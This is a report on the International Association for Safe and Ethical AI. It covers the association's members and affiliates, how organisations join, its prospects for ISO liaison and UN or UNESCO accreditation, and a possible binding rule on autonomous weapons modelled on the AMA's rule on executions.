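The best-documented benefit of membership is access to the leadership. Members put questions to Russell at the January 2026 webinar, and one asked how AI could respect the values of different cultures. According to Stellar Moments, Russell replied that even fairness varies, since some countries let life insurers charge men and women different prices and others do not. He said he wants AI systems that are unsure what people prefer, learn by watching them and defer to their judgement, rather than systems programmed with one set of values.

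Whether IASEAI's members can vote depends on its bylaws. American nonprofits may call people members without giving them a vote. In California, for example, a person is legally a member only if the organisation's articles or bylaws grant a vote on certain matters, such as the choice of directors. IASEAI's members probably have no vote, since there is no public sign of an election.

### How many have joined

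The association has more than 2,000 members, according to an undated CDAC Network announcement that was online by June 2026. It had 136 affiliates as of 29 January 2026, according to Stellar Moments. There are no reliable earlier figures for members or affiliates, so their growth rates can't be calculated.

Stellar Moments also places the 136 affiliates in "over 100 countries", which is hard to believe. If they covered 101 countries, at least 66 of those countries would have exactly one affiliate each, yet the five affiliates described below are all in Western Europe or the United States. Summify's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASAI)*, a machine-made summary of a video, is a weak source but more plausible. It lists over 120 affiliates in "dozens of countries" and several thousand members. More than 2,000 individuals could easily come from 100 countries, so the webinar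 summary has probably combined the number of affiliates with the number of countries the members come from.

### How an organisation becomes an affiliate

At least some affiliates join by invitation. ICT4Peace reports that it "had been invited to become an Affiliate". Before that, it had hosted Russell at a colloquium in Zurich and then attended the first Paris conference. CDAC also took part in that conference before it joined, which suggests that the event helped the association recruit.

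Other affiliates say only that they have joined, which could mean that they applied. The association gained nearly ten affiliates a month between its incorporation in November 2024 and the webinar. With so few staff, it probably did not seek out every one.

No affiliate mentions a fee, a contract or a code of conduct. CDAC calls the affiliates "mission-aligned", so an organisation presumably has to share the general aim of safe and ethical AI, but it may not have to support the association's particular policies. CDAC presents IASEAI as pushing for enforceable rules, while the Institute for Ethics in AI describes it as bringing together organisations committed to "research, collaboration and dialogue" and does not mention campaigning. A university institute would also be reluctant to endorse a list of policies on which its own researchers may disagree.

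Affiliation is therefore best understood as support for IASEAI's mission. To show that 136 organisations backed its red lines for AI systems, IASEAI would need to ask them to sign a statement.

### Listings and roles

Most affiliates that have written about joining seem to have gained little beyond a public link to the association. Renaissance Numérique announced in November 2025 that it had joined and described this as continuing its work on AI literacy and civil society's role in AI governance. It named no task it would do for the association. The Institute for Ethics in AI published a two-sentence announcement.

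Sentio University's *Leading the Way* makes the largest claims. Sentio, an American university that trains therapists, announced its affiliation before the February 2026 conference. It wrote that it was "already at the table helping to regulate" AI and was helping to write the rulebook for the next generation of therapists. But IASEAI has no regulatory power, and Sentio doesn't mention any committee or working group it serves on.

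Sentio has compared how leading language models respond to people in a mental-health crisis, and its clinicians test AI systems with UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. This work is directly relevant to one of the association's priorities for 2026, stopping AI systems from making children emotionally dependent. If the Council set up a working group on that subject, Sentio would be an obvious candidate.

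| Affiliate | What it is | How it describes joining | Role it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT4Peace | Swiss foundation | Accepted an invitation | None |
| Renaissance Numérique | French think tank | "Has joined" | None |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | Oxford research institute | Became an "affiliate member" | None |
| Sentio University | American university for therapists | Became an affiliate | None, though it claims influence on policy |
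| CDAC Network | Humanitarian network | Became an affiliate | Its director sits on the Council and chairs a working group |

CDAC is the exception, but its role may not come from its affiliation. Its executive director, Helen McElhinney, sits on the Council in her own name. Other Council members work for Hugging Face and IBM, and there is no sign that either company is an affiliate. The association seems to choose Council members and recruit organisations separately, though in CDAC's case the two coincided. An organisation that wants a part in the work would probably do better to put forward a suitable person than to rely on affiliation alone.

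Some links are even looser. A laboratory at Purdue University, for example, lists IASEAI as a "partner", with the association's standard description of itself. Purdue does not claim to be an affiliate, and the listing includes no joint project.

Even a bare listing connects an affiliate with well-known scientists while requiring almost nothing from it, and gives the association a long and varied list of supporters to point to. But a list of 136 names is little evidence of how many organisations would do any work.

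### Regional chapters and a place at ISO

At the January 2026 webinar, IASEAI set out plans, including regional chapters, that could give its members and affiliates more to do. Chapters could advise on local law and hold meetings for members who cannot travel to Paris. They could also correct a Western bias in the association's work. Russell told the webinar that systems trained on American or other Western data may not suit other places, and that many of India's hundreds of languages have very little digital text. Members in India would know far more about this than a board in California. The association does not appear to have announced a chapter by December 2026.

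IASEAI also wants a formal liaison with ISO. Companies often follow ISO standards to reassure customers, and governments can refer to them in law. National standards bodies vote on the standards, but an organisation in liaison can read drafts, comment on them and send experts to meetings. ISO has three categories of liaison: A is for organisations that contribute to the work of a whole committee, B is for those that ask to be kept informed, and C is for those that do technical work in a single working group.

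The natural committee for IASEAI is the one on artificial intelligence, which ISO runs with its sister body for electrical standards. In June 2026, ISO listed 26 organisations in category A for this committee and three in category C. IASEAI, which has no corporate backing, was in neither category. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and support, was in category A, as were the OECD, UNESCO and Consumers International. IASEAI may have applied since then or approached another committee.

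IASEAI's membership should help an application to ISO for category A. For this category, ISO looks for nonprofits that have members across the world or a broad region and a way of reaching consensus on the advice they give. IASEAI easily meets the first condition, but to meet the second it would have to show how it consults its members before speaking for them.

### Accreditation with the UN and UNESCO

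"UN accreditation" usually means consultative status with the Economic and Social Council, the UN body that deals with nongovernmental organisations. It lets an organisation attend many UN meetings, submit written statements and sometimes speak, but not vote.

The council's 1996 rules require an applicant to have existed for at least two years. IASEAI incorporated in November 2024, so it has only just become eligible. Applications close on 1 June each year for review the following year, and a committee of governments is therefore unlikely to consider one from IASEAI before 2028. Some organisations then wait years longer while member governments send them questions.

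Two other rules could be harder for IASEAI to meet. An applicant's members should control its policies through voting rights or another democratic and transparent process. Its money should also come mainly from its members or national branches, and if it does not, the applicant has to explain why and disclose its donors. IASEAI has published no voting rules and depends on one large funder. Many accredited charities rely on grants, so its funding need not disqualify it, but applying would push the association to be clearer about what its members can decide.

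IASEAI held its second conference at UNESCO House in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026, as Werner (2026) announced shortly beforehand in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26*. UNESCO has a separate scheme for accrediting official partners, but use of its building is easily confused with accreditation. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*, an account of a talk at the conference, names UNESCO in its title and mentions IASEAI only in the text. There is no public sign that UNESCO had accredited the association by December 2026.

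### A binding rule on autonomous weapons

A possible binding principle on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, would change membership more than any other plan. It would be modelled on the American Medical Association's rule on executions, which lets doctors hold any opinion on the death penalty but forbids them to take part in carrying it out. The rule defines taking part to include administering the drugs, monitoring the prisoner's vital signs and giving technical advice, but not certifying the death after someone else has declared it.

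An ethics council within the AMA can hear a case against a member and censure, suspend or expel them. Expulsion has limited force because most American doctors do not belong to the AMA, and an expelled doctor keeps the licence to practise, which comes from a state board. North Carolina's board said in 2007 that it could discipline doctors who took part in executions, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that it had no power to do so. The American Board of Anesthesiology warned in 2010 that it could revoke the certificates of anaesthetists who took part. This is a stronger penalty because many hospitals require the certificate, so a doctor who loses it can also lose their job.

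The heaviest penalty IASEAI could impose would be expulsion, because AI researchers need no licence or certificate to work, so it has none to revoke. Most researchers have never joined the association, so expulsion could not affect them. Even to expel a member, IASEAI would need a written rule that members accept when they join, a complaints process, a panel to hear complaints and a right of appeal.

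Writing the rule would be harder than it was for the AMA, because thousands of people contribute to a weapon and only a few take part in an execution. A researcher who improves the way drones recognise objects may be helping farmers, a rescue service or an army, and may not know which. The association would have to decide whether the rule covered general research like this or only work on a weapon itself, and whether it applied to affiliates, which could matter to those from industry. Breaches would also be hard to prove, since much military work is secret.

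The rule could still help members who already object to such work. An engineer who refuses a weapons project could point to a professional duty as well as a personal belief, and several colleagues in the same association could refuse together. This depends on members accepting the rule as their own, which is more likely if they voted for it. By December 2026, IASEAI did not appear to have published a draft or said who would approve one.
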